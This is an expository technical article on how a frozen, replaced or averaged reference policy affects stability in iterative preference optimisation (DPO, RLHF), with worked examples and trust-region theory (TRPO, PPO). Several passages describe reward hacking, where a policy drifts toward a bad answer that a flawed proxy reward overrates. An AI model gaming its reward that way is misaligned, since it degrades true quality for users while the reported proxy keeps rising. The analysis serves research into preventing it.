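# What a Fixed Reference Policy Does for Stability in Iterative Preference Optimization

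## What is a reference policy, and what happens to it when training is repeated?

A reference policy is a fixed copy of a language model that lets developers measure how far another copy moves as it learns. They use one when they train a model on preferences. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a person or a program picks the best, and an update makes answers of that kind more likely. The update usually includes a penalty for distance from the reference. If this happens once, the obvious reference is the model as it stood before training. But developers now often repeat the cycle with fresh answers each time. At the start of the second round, they can use either the original model or the one the first round produced as the reference, and the choice affects how far the model can move and how stable its training is.

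In this literature, a policy is a language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. For a given prompt, π(y) is the probability of response y. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. The starting model, π_0, is usually a pretrained model that has had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on good example answers.

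### Preferences, rewards and distance

People struggle to give an answer an absolute score and find it easier to choose between two, which is the reason that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give for training on comparisons. To turn comparisons into something a model can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of winning:

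P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, response A wins 73% of comparisons with B if its score is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. The model also can't represent circular preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) consider these cycles common in practice, because raters differ from one another and weigh several qualities at once. Dong and colleagues concede that Bradley-Terry may miss much of human preference, but keep it as a useful approximation.

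A reward model is a network that estimates r(y). Developers typically give the starting model a final layer that outputs a single number, then train it to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. The reward model learns about quality only from the responses that raters compared, so its scores are less reliable for responses unlike those. It is therefore a proxy reward, an imperfect score that training maximises in place of what people want, and a policy optimised hard against it can produce responses that score well but read badly.

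Distance between policies is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B. The reference gives each of them 50%, and training has moved the policy to 90% for A and 10% for B. The divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies gives 0.51. Preference training normally uses the first order, which penalizes the policy most for putting probability where the reference puts almost none, and only a little for abandoning responses that the reference would have produced.

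### The objective and its solution

Training then looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The number β is the penalty strength, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference. Dong and colleagues write η for β. Chen and colleagues put the inverse of their parameter in front of the KL term, so a larger value in their work means a weaker penalty.

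This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and it only makes the probabilities add up to one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states that, for any policy π, J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so J(π) is highest exactly when π = π_opt.

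The formula reweights the reference policy by multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, the solution gives A the following probability.

| Probability of A under the reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

At moderate penalties the reference dominates, and a good response that the starting model rarely produces stays rare. At β = 0.1 the reward nearly cancels the difference between the two rows. A response with probability zero under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reads the procedure as Bayesian inference, and the formula fits that reading, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this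 reading the trained policy is meant to produce a spread of responses, whereas maximising reward alone would favour a policy that always gives the top-scoring one.

Nobody can compute Z for real text, because the sum runs over every possible response. The older route is to approach the solution by reinforcement learning, with r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score for each sampled response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both Z and the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, follows in three lines, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one:

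1. Take logarithms of the solution and rearrange: r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.
2. Put this into Bradley-Terry, where log Z cancels because only the gap counts: P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β · log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β · log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).
3. Adjust π to make the observed choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(y_w beats y_l).

DPO still uses the reference policy, because it treats β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of a response. A policy identical to its reference therefore gives every response an implicit reward of zero. DPO weights each pair's update by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), which is 0.5 when the policy equals the reference and falls to 0.27 when the implicit reward of the preferred response, y_w, is one point higher than that of y_l. The weight keeps shrinking as the policy favors y_w more strongly relative to the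 reference.

### One round, and four choices inside it

A round is one cycle of sampling responses, comparing them and updating the policy. Dong and colleagues start from a supervised fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and run three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the current policy writes several responses per prompt, half of them with more random sampling. A reward model ranks the responses, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The researchers then run DPO on all the pairs collected so far, with β = 0.1. Developers repeat the cycle because it can produce a better model than ordinary DPO on a dataset collected in advance. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a strong model judges answers against a baseline's, the model trained over three rounds won 31.3% of comparisons, against 22.5% for a version the researchers trained with ordinary DPO on such a dataset.

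Four separate decisions sit inside that recipe, and papers often change two or three of them at once.

Each round requires choosing which policy to use in the penalty and which checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) to start the update from. Dong and colleagues keep the starting model in the penalty in all three rounds but start each update from the latest policy. The closed-form solution depends on π_ref, r and β but not on the checkpoint, so with perfect optimisation the checkpoint would affect only how training reaches the final policy. Real training stops well short of perfect optimisation, so the checkpoint can matter, but Dong and colleagues saw no harm from starting with the latest policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had used the same frozen reference but returned to the starting model's weights in each round. Continuing from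 the latest weights instead halved the training time.

Many experiments change the starting checkpoint and the reference policy together. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares two versions of iterative DPO on models with an implanted persona. In the first, each cycle uses the previous cycle's model as both the starting checkpoint and the reference. In the second, every cycle uses the original model for both. The persona's traits grew stronger over the cycles only in the first version. Because both the checkpoint and the reference changed, this difference cannot be attributed to the reference alone.

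Repeated training also requires a choice of which policy generates the responses. On-policy sampling draws them from the policy being trained. The alternative is a dataset from another source, often the starting model, which becomes less representative of the current policy as training proceeds. Dong and colleagues cite a run from Anthropic's Claude project in which responses had become, on average, more than exp(25) times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model, a factor of about 70 billion. Comparisons between the starting model's responses provide little information about a policy that different. In their mathematical model of repeated training, Chen and colleagues use separate parameters for sampling and the reference. λ sets the share of responses that come from the current policy, and α sets how closely the reference follows that policy. Separating them makes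 it possible to study the effect of freezing the reference while sampling stays fully on-policy, as in Dong and colleagues' recipe.

The judge can also stay fixed or change between rounds. Dong and colleagues use the same reward model throughout. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two ways to keep the proxy reward accurate as the policy changes: retraining the reward model on new data from the current policy, and penalising KL to the initial policy. Retraining adapts the judge to the current policy but requires new labels, while the penalty keeps the policy close to where the judge was trained. If the two are substitutes in this way, a frozen reference should matter less when the judge is retrained, and an experiment with a fixed judge may overstate the value of a frozen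 reference for a pipeline that collects new human labels every round. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, also list stronger outside models as judges, and self-rewarding methods, in which the policy grades its own responses and the judge therefore changes whenever the policy does.

### Frozen, replaced and averaged references

A frozen reference stays the starting model in every round. A replaced reference becomes the latest policy at the start of each round, which *TPMM-DPO* (2026) writes as π_ref(t+1) = π_t. The paper warns that any bias noisy preferences introduce into π_t then becomes part of the reference for round t+1. Replacement also changes the overall objective. Xiong and colleagues observe that a method using the last round's policy as its reference resembles the classic algorithms that maximise reward with no lasting penalty, whereas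 a frozen reference keeps the penalised objective in force. The closed-form solution determines how far the policy can move over repeated rounds in each case.

A reference reset sets the reference to the current policy. The trainer chooses the interval, which need not match a round. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) resets the reference every τ training steps within a single DPO run on a fixed dataset, and calls this a hard update. In DPO, a reset also returns all implicit rewards to zero, so pairs whose weight had dropped to 0.27 count at 0.5 again. Gorbatovski and colleagues want this effect because they suspect that DPO otherwise drifts into a flat region of its loss where the preferred responses keep losing probability.

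In the other variant from Gorbatovski and colleagues, the soft update, the reference's parameters become α times the policy's plus (1 − α) times their own old values after every training step. This is usually called an exponential moving average (EMA). The starting model's share of the reference shrinks toward zero, but at very different speeds depending on the setting. At α = 0.6, which Gorbatovski and colleagues use, it falls to about 1% after five steps. *TUR-DPO* (2026) retains 99.5% of the old reference at each update, so the share takes about 140 updates to fall by half. Chen and colleagues analyse a different kind of mixture, in which each round's reference is proportional to π_t(y)^α · π_0(y)^(1−α). The starting model is the fixed base, so for any α below 1 it keeps a constant share however many rounds go by. Setting α = 0 gives the frozen reference, and α = 1 gives the replaced one.

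Some methods have no reference policy. Xiao and colleagues put SimPO and ORPO in this group and say these methods are appealing because, unlike DPO, they don't need to hold a second model in memory and run it on every example.

### Two jobs for one term

Early work used the penalty to limit how far the policy ended up from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses it to keep responses varied, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in tasks where raters judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token to reduce overoptimization of the reward model, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Rafailov and colleagues also say the penalty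 keeps the policy within the reward model's valid range, and add that it prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers.

A reference can also keep each update small enough to be reliable. Zhang studies training in which many machines generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the model, and centres the penalty on whichever copy produced the data. The solution has the same formula as before, with that copy in place of π_ref, but the penalty now keeps the update near the responses that the trainer has seen. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, likewise treat the reference as a local anchor, which stays fixed for a stretch of optimisation and is then replaced by the latest policy.

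In the first round the two jobs coincide, because the starting model is also the latest policy, but from the second round on they differ. With the frozen 50/50 reference, an update that flips the policy from 90/10 to 10/90 leaves its divergence from the reference at 0.37 nats. The penalty therefore doesn't change, even though the new policy is 1.76 nats from the previous one. A reference replaced each round with the latest policy would penalize the full 1.76 nats. But it would barely penalize a long series of small moves in one direction, because no term in the objective adds them up.

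Whether freezing the reference policy helps is an open question, with theoretical results on both sides. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated training converges under conditions that a fixed reference makes easier to meet. Huang and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from a fixed base model can stall a basic reinforcement learning algorithm for exponentially many steps. Resetting the reference mitigates this problem.

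## How far can the policy travel over many rounds?

The closed-form solution determines exactly how far the policy can move if every round finds the best policy for its objective and the rewards never change. Real training meets neither condition, but the ideal case is still the place to start because it shows where the policy ends up under each kind of reference. It is then easier to see what changes when rounds stop before finding the best policy or the reward estimates are updated.

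### Where exact rounds lead

With a frozen reference, every round has the same solution:

π_t(y) = π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The round number t doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the target is the same in every round, and a policy that reaches it in round 1 has no further to move. Extra rounds still help in practice, because the policy seldom reaches the target in one round and fresh responses improve the estimate of r.

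The target can't be very far from the starting model. Let R be the highest reward minus the lowest. Z is the starting model's average of exp(r/β), so it lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(r/β). The ratio π_t(y)/π_0(y) therefore lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses this bound. KL from the starting model is an average of the logarithm of the ratio, so it never exceeds R/β nats.

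A second argument gives the same cap without assuming exact optimisation. The starting model has no KL penalty, so its score on the objective is its average reward. Another policy can match that score only if β times its KL is no larger than its gain in average reward, which is at most R.

A version of the cap still holds when preferences are cyclic and no reward function can represent them. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies training toward an equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat once the KL penalty is applied to both. The probability of winning a comparison replaces the reward, and the cap becomes 1/(2β). The factor of one half arises because any policy wins half its comparisons against itself.

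A replaced reference changes the sum. Round 1 ends at π_0 · exp(r/β), up to normalisation. Round 2 takes that policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After t rounds:

π_t(y) = π_0(y) · exp(t · r(y)/β) / Z_t

This is the solution of a single round with penalty β/t. Ackermann and colleagues derive the same equivalence for reference resets, although the two methods gave different true rewards in their experiments. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which trains image generators, calls the effect "accumulated tilting" and links it to increasingly peaked policies and reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

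DPO accumulates in this way even though the raters' preferences don't get any stronger from one round to the next. Replacing the reference returns all implicit rewards to zero, so the loss depends only on what the policy adds in the current round, and fitting the same 73% preference adds the same shift again. At β = 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used, a one-point reward gap multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(10), or about 22,000. Three rounds fitted exactly, with the reference replaced each time, would multiply them by exp(30), or about ten trillion.

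### Three responses, five rounds

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is dull and harmless, B is good, and C is a bad answer that the reward model overrates. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. If β = 1, each round is solved exactly, and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round, the results are as follows.

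| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 70% | 45% | 21% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Probability of B | 29% | 50% | 63% | 55% | 16% |
| Probability of C | 1% | 5% | 16% | 38% | 83% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| Average true reward | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| KL from the start (nats) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.59 | 3.58 |

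With a frozen reference, the policy keeps the values in the "Round 1" column in every later round. C never exceeds about 5%, and true reward stays at 0.46.

Replacing the reference does no visible harm in the early rounds. Most of the probability leaving A goes to B, so true reward rises even though C's probability is also growing. But the odds of C against B, which start at 1 to 29, are multiplied by e each round, and C overtakes B in round 4. The proxy reward rises throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the problem.

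The KL penalty between successive rounds doesn't show how far the policy has moved from its starting point either. Each round moves the policy at most 0.18 nats from the previous one, and the five moves add up to only 0.75 nats. The final policy is 3.58 nats from the start, nearly five times as much, because the KL divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last. A trainer who watched only the KL from one round to the next would see small, steady updates.

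Freezing the reference is not enough to prevent this. With a frozen reference and β = 0.2, the factor exp(r/β) becomes exp(5r), and the first round already gives the result in the last column of the table, with 83% for C and a true reward of −0.67. The result depends on the total budget, the number that multiplies r in the exponent, which is 1/β for a frozen reference and t/β after t rounds for a replaced one. A trainer who planned five rounds with a replaced reference could set β = 5 and finish with C at a harmless 5%. A frozen reference fixes the budget in advance, whereas replacing the reference enlarges it with each additional round.

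A budget can also be too small. In this example, true reward peaks at about 0.50 with a budget near 1.6, which a frozen reference reaches at β ≈ 0.63. The trainer can't locate that peak because only the proxy reward is available during training.

When rounds are exact, frozen and replaced references yield the same proxy reward at a given KL from the starting policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the policies found by varying the penalty strength achieve the best possible trade-off between reward and KL from the reference. Exact rounds always produce one of these policies, whether the reference is frozen or replaced. If an experiment finds that one kind of reference earns more proxy reward at the same KL from the starting policy, the difference must come from inexact rounds.

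With a replaced reference, KL from the start can't exceed −log π_0(y) for the top-scoring response y, however many rounds are run. This ceiling is 4.6 nats for C. For real text it is too high to be any protection. For example, it is 139 nats for a response of 200 tokens that each have probability one half.

Accumulation is harmful here only because the proxy reward is wrong about C. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies tasks where a program checks the answer and awards 1 or 0. The method resets the reference periodically, and in the exact case each reset adds 1/β to the log-odds of a correct answer. If the starting model gets a prompt right 1% of the time and β = 1, a frozen reference keeps accuracy on that prompt at 2.7% no matter how many rounds are run, while a replaced reference raises it to 60%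 after five rounds and 99.6% after ten. If the checker is sound, the frozen reference's cap only does harm. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) scored higher on mathematics with a replaced reference than with a fixed one.

### Fixed centres and moving centres

In optimisation theory, adding a penalty for distance from a fixed point is called Tikhonov regularisation. If the point moves to the latest solution after each step, the procedure is called the proximal point method. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) cites Rockafellar (1976), among other sources, for this method.

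Suppose we want to maximise −(x − 10)², with a penalty equal to the squared distance between x and a centre that starts at 0. If the centre stays at 0, the answer is 5, halfway to the peak, however many times we solve the problem. The gap between 5 and 10 is the bias of Tikhonov regularisation. If the centre moves to each new answer, the answers are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, approaching 10, and the bias shrinks towards zero.

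Now suppose a measurement error puts the peak at 12 instead of 10. The fixed-centre answer moves from 5 to 6, so it takes in only half the error. The moving centre ends at 12 and takes in all of it. A fixed centre is stable because it keeps pulling the answer towards a point that the error didn't affect, but this pull also causes the bias.

Preference training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy. Moving probability to the top-scoring response always raises expected reward, so only the penalty stops the policy from moving all of it there. If the latest policy replaces the reference each round, each round becomes a proximal step, with the penalty measured from that latest policy. Repeating these KL-penalised steps is a form of mirror descent, and it moves the policy towards always giving the top-scoring response.

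*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves a guarantee of this type for iterative DPO with exact rounds and a replaced reference. If π_best is the optimal policy according to the preferences, then:

KL(π_best ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ KL(π_best ‖ π_t) − KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)

Every round that changes the policy is guaranteed to bring it closer to the optimum for whatever supplied the preferences, even when true reward collapses. In the three-response example, the proxy's optimum is to give C every time. KL from that policy to the trained one starts at 4.6 nats, falls to 3.1, 1.8 and 1.0 over the first three rounds, and reaches 0.2 after five. This is also why the word "bias" is misleading. A frozen reference biases the result away from the proxy's optimum, which can be better when the proxy is wrong.

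Nothing forces a trainer to pick only one centre. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* penalises KL from the frozen reference with weight β and KL from the latest policy with a separate weight, here called τ. The two penalties act like a single penalty of weight β + τ towards a mixture of both policies. In the setting with a fixed reward, write the policy after t rounds as π_0 · exp(s_t · r), up to normalisation, so that s_t is the budget used so far. Solving one round gives:

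s_(t+1) = (τ · s_t + 1) / (β + τ)

With β = 1 and τ = 4, the values are 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and so on, approaching 1, which is the frozen reference's budget. The β term determines where the policy ends up, and the τ term determines what fraction of the remaining distance it covers each round, which is one fifth here.

The same calculation applies to the mixed reference of Chen and colleagues, which gives the latest policy weight α and the starting model weight 1 − α. The budget then settles at 1/(β(1 − α)), which is 5 when β = 1 and α = 0.8, as in the last column of the table. Keeping a constant weight on the starting model therefore guarantees a limit, though the limit can be loose. An exponential moving average doesn't guarantee one because it doesn't keep that weight constant.

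### What He, Yuan and Gu prove about iterative DPO

He and colleagues formulate each round of iterative DPO with a replaced reference as a proximal problem, which maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the latest policy. They say the procedure "resembles" the proximal point method. The match isn't perfect, because each round re-estimates the reward while the classical method keeps the same objective throughout.

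Their first theorem extends the accumulation formula to rewards that change. Let r_i be the implicit reward that DPO learns in round i. Without the momentum term that they add later, the policy after t rounds is:

π_t(y) = π_0(y) · exp((r_1(y) + … + r_t(y))/β) / Z_t

The main result bounds how far the policy's expected reward falls below that of always choosing the best response. One of the bound's two parts, the optimisation error, shrinks like β/T, where T is the number of rounds. If the starting model gives the best response with a small probability p, this error is at most log((1 − p)/p) · β/T. For the proxy reward in the three-response example, the bound after five rounds is 0.92, while the real gap is 0.17.

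The statistical error comes from estimating rewards with only N comparisons per round, and it grows with the number of rounds, T. He and colleagues' formula for this error contains a coverage coefficient for each round, which compares the final policy's probabilities with those of the policy that produced that round's responses. If these coefficients stay constant, the error grows in proportion to T/β, which is faster than the √T growth they give in their summary.

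Both errors then depend on the number of rounds T and the penalty β only through T/β, which is again the total budget. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the budget that balances the two errors grows as the fourth root of N, so a trainer would need sixteen times as many comparisons per round to justify doubling the budget.

Even that is optimistic, because the coefficients don't stay constant. For the first round's data in the three-response example, the coefficient is about 22 if training stops after one round and about 7,000 if it continues to five. It grows because the early comparisons rarely included C, which the final policy gives most of the time. The proof also assumes a fixed bound on β · |log(π(y)/π_t(y))| for all the policies. Applied to the first and last policies, this bound limits total movement, but replacing the reference doesn't enforce such a limit. In the example, the bound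 would have to be at least 1.6 for one round and 5.6 for five. The theorem therefore supports a moderate number of rounds better than an indefinite series.

He and colleagues also ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a small reward model called PairRM as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 17.1% to 25.4%, 26.9% and 30.0%. The average response grew from 1,676 to 2,736 characters, which they attribute to PairRM's bias toward longer answers accumulating as the model trains on its own output. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the average fell from 7.64 to 7.43. The formula predicts that a steady bias in the judge will add up round after round, but without a run that used a frozen reference, we can't tell how much of the growth in length came from replacing the reference.

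The paper proposes adding momentum, which pushes each update further in the direction the policy has just moved. By the paper's first theorem, the momentum setting it uses makes each round's reward count up to 1.43 times in the long run. If each round is solved exactly, this has the same long-run effect as lowering β by 30%. After three rounds, momentum had raised the win rate to 31.7% and the average response length to 2,950 characters.

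### When rounds are inexact or the rewards change

Suppose each round covers only half of the way to its target. With a frozen reference, and each round starting from the latest weights, the policy reaches 50%, 75% and 88% of the budget 1/β in the first three rounds, then gradually levels off near the full budget. With a replaced reference, each round adds half of 1/β, so the total still has no limit. Unfinished rounds therefore slow both procedures but do not change whether the total is limited.

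Errors in direction matter more. Shu and colleagues show that a policy that scores δ below the best possible value of the objective is δ/β nats from the target. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.05 puts the policy half a nat away. This error doesn't change the next round's target if the reference is frozen, but it carries over into that target if the new policy replaces the reference.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* puts both effects into one bound.

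That 2020 paper analyses mirror descent over K rounds with step size η, which corresponds to 1/β. The starting policy's influence on the result, good or bad, is KL(π_best ‖ π_0)/(ηK), which shrinks to zero as K grows. An error of size ε in every round adds εK to the distance from the best policy. The standard theory of the proximal point method allows inexact steps if the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. A fixed number of comparisons per round doesn't ensure that, though random errors can partly cancel.

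Inexact rounds also break the equivalence between t rounds at β and one round at β/t, because the two routes need different amounts of data. Shu and colleagues calculate the effective number of samples when drawing from the reference to learn a given target. If a correct answer starts at 1%, going straight to β = 0.2 reduces N samples to an effective N/36, since a few rare successes carry nearly all the weight. Five steps at β = 1 reach the same target, and if each step draws fresh samples from the latest policy, the effective number never falls below N/1.3. A trainer can also get much of this benefit with a frozen reference by sampling from the current policy.

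When rewards change between rounds, a policy trained with a replaced reference depends on their sum, r_1 + … + r_t, while one trained with a frozen reference depends only on the latest estimate. Suppose raters catch the mistake about C after round 1, and its reward drops from 2 to the true value of −1 from round 2 onwards. With a frozen reference, round 2 removes the effect of the mistake, so C falls to 0.2% and true reward settles at 0.53. With a replaced reference, C is still at 0.9% after round 2, but by round 5 it has almost vanished, B has reached 98%, and true reward is 0.98.

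This qualifies the warning in *TPMM-DPO* that errors in a replaced reference may grow as rounds continue. In the exact arithmetic, a mistake made in one round permanently shifts the log-odds of C by a fixed amount, here 3 nats, and later rounds can outweigh that shift. The error grows only if later rounds repeat the mistake, which always happens with a fixed reward model but may not happen with new human labels.

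New labels can correct the mistake about C only if C is among the responses that raters see. As the policy moves toward C, the mistake does more harm, but raters also see C more often. With eight responses per prompt, C appears for about 8% of prompts like this one when its probability is 1%, and for 75% when its probability is 16%.

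## What do trust-region methods guarantee, and why does their anchor move?

Trust-region methods limit how far one update can move a policy, so that estimates made from the current policy's samples still hold for the next one. Researchers developed them for simulated robots and games, and the proofs behind these methods are the usual theoretical support for a KL penalty in training. But those proofs use the distance from the latest policy, not from the starting model.

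The exact rounds in the previous section assumed that every response's reward was known, but a trainer has only samples, and trust-region methods address the problem this creates. In the same three-response prompt, the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Suppose a trainer draws 100 responses from the starting model, learns their true rewards, and wants to predict how a different policy would do. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies each reward by the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting model.

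For the policy after one round, which gives C a probability of 5%, the true value is 0.46, and the estimate is about 0.50, 0.46 or 0.41 when C appears zero, one or two times in the sample. For the policy after five rounds, which gives C 83%, the true value is −0.67, but the same three samples give estimates of 0.16, −0.67 and −1.50 because each occurrence of C is weighted by 83. C is absent from 37% of such samples, and then there is no way to tell from the data how bad the policy is.

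In tasks with many steps, changing the policy also changes which states it visits. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. If a policy changes an early token, it moves into contexts that the old policy rarely reached. *Safe Policy Iteration* notes that one policy's value estimates predict another's performance well when the two visit similar states, as similar policies do.

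### Conservative policy iteration

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) begins with a problem with greedy updates, which switch at every state to the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are off by up to e, the new policy can be worse than the old one by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as one now. At γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 198e.

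Their remedy is to mix only a little of the proposed policy π′ into the old one:

π_new = (1 − m) · π_old + m · π′

To see what this achieves, write V(π) for a policy's expected total reward. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the old policy's average behaviour in that state, and A_max is the largest size an advantage can have. Let G be the average advantage of the actions π′ would choose, taken over the states that the old policy visits. A trainer can estimate G from existing samples. A slightly simplified version of the bound is:

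V(π_new) − V(π_old) ≥ m · G/(1 − γ) − 2γ · A_max · m²/(1 − γ)²

The gain grows in proportion to m and the penalty in proportion to m², so if G is positive, a small enough m guarantees improvement. The penalty covers the steps after the new policy first departs from the old one, when the states may no longer be the ones in the data. A policy gets through 200 steps without a departure only 13% of the time with m = 0.01, but 95% of the time with m = 0.00025.

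The theory gives roughly that second value. With rewards between 0 and 1, values rescaled to the same range, γ = 0.99 and G = 0.1, the safe m is 0.00025. The new policy follows the proposal at one step in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The algorithm stops when G is too small to distinguish from estimation error, because improvement is no longer certain.

Improvement at every step also doesn't guarantee a good policy in reasonable time. In a two-state problem that Kakade and Langford construct, tiny exact gradient steps keep raising the average reward, but the chance of visiting one of the states falls from 0.2 to about one in ten million. The policy then learns almost nothing in that state, and the reward stays nearly flat for a long time. Kakade and Langford address this by restarting training from a wide spread of states. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration (2025)* notes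 that conservative policy iteration still has no version for approximate value functions, such as neural networks, that guarantees improvement at every step.

### The TRPO bound

Mixtures of policies are awkward to work with when the policy is a neural network. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the result to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions. They use a surrogate objective, a stand-in for V(π) that the trainer can estimate from old samples:

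L(π) = V(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) · Σ_a π(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

The term ρ_old(s) is the discounted frequency with which the old policy visits state s, and A_old(s, a) is the advantage of action a there. The surrogate therefore combines the new policy's choices with the old policy's states. At π = π_old it has the correct value and slope, and it becomes less accurate as the policy moves away. The bound limits the damage:

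V(π) ≥ L(π) − C · KL_max(π_old ‖ π), with C = 4γ · A_max/(1 − γ)²

KL_max is the largest KL divergence at any state. Its first argument is the old policy, which reverses the usual order in preference training, but *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization (2026)* notes that the guarantee holds in either order.

Call the right-hand side M(π). The guarantee takes three steps:

1. M(π_old) = V(π_old), because the surrogate is exact at the old policy and its divergence from itself is zero.
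2. If π_new maximises M, then M(π_new) ≥ M(π_old).
3. V(π_new) ≥ M(π_new), by the bound.

So V(π_new) ≥ V(π_old). Repeating the procedure from each new policy produces a sequence whose expected reward never falls, provided the advantages are exact.

In preference training, though, V is the expected proxy reward, which rose in every round of the three-response example even as true reward collapsed. A trust region protects against errors in estimating V, but not against the proxy itself being the wrong objective.

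The steps for which improvement is guaranteed are also tiny. Language-model trainers often don't discount, and the factor γ/(1 − γ)² then becomes T(T − 1)/2 for a response of T tokens, or 19,900 for 200 tokens. If advantages can be as large as 1, a divergence of one millionth of a nat at a single context lowers the bound by 0.08. Schulman and colleagues found that the theoretical penalty made steps too small to be practical. Their practical algorithm maximises the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the average KL from the old policy. This gives up the guarantee of improvement, but *Constrained Policy Optimization (2017)* proves a limit, which depends on δ, on how much an update of this kind can reduce performance.

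### Clipping as a cheap substitute

TRPO needs a fairly complicated optimiser to enforce its limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), replaced the limit with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code. For each sampled action, let ρ be its probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises the average of:

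min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged between 0.8 and 1.2 and otherwise returns the nearer limit. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The same is true of cutting the probability by more than 20% when the advantage is negative. Taking the minimum limits the effect of clipping to these two cases. When an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction, the objective still includes the full penalty, so the gradient can correct it. After several passes over the batch, the updated policy generates the next batch and all the ratios return to 1.

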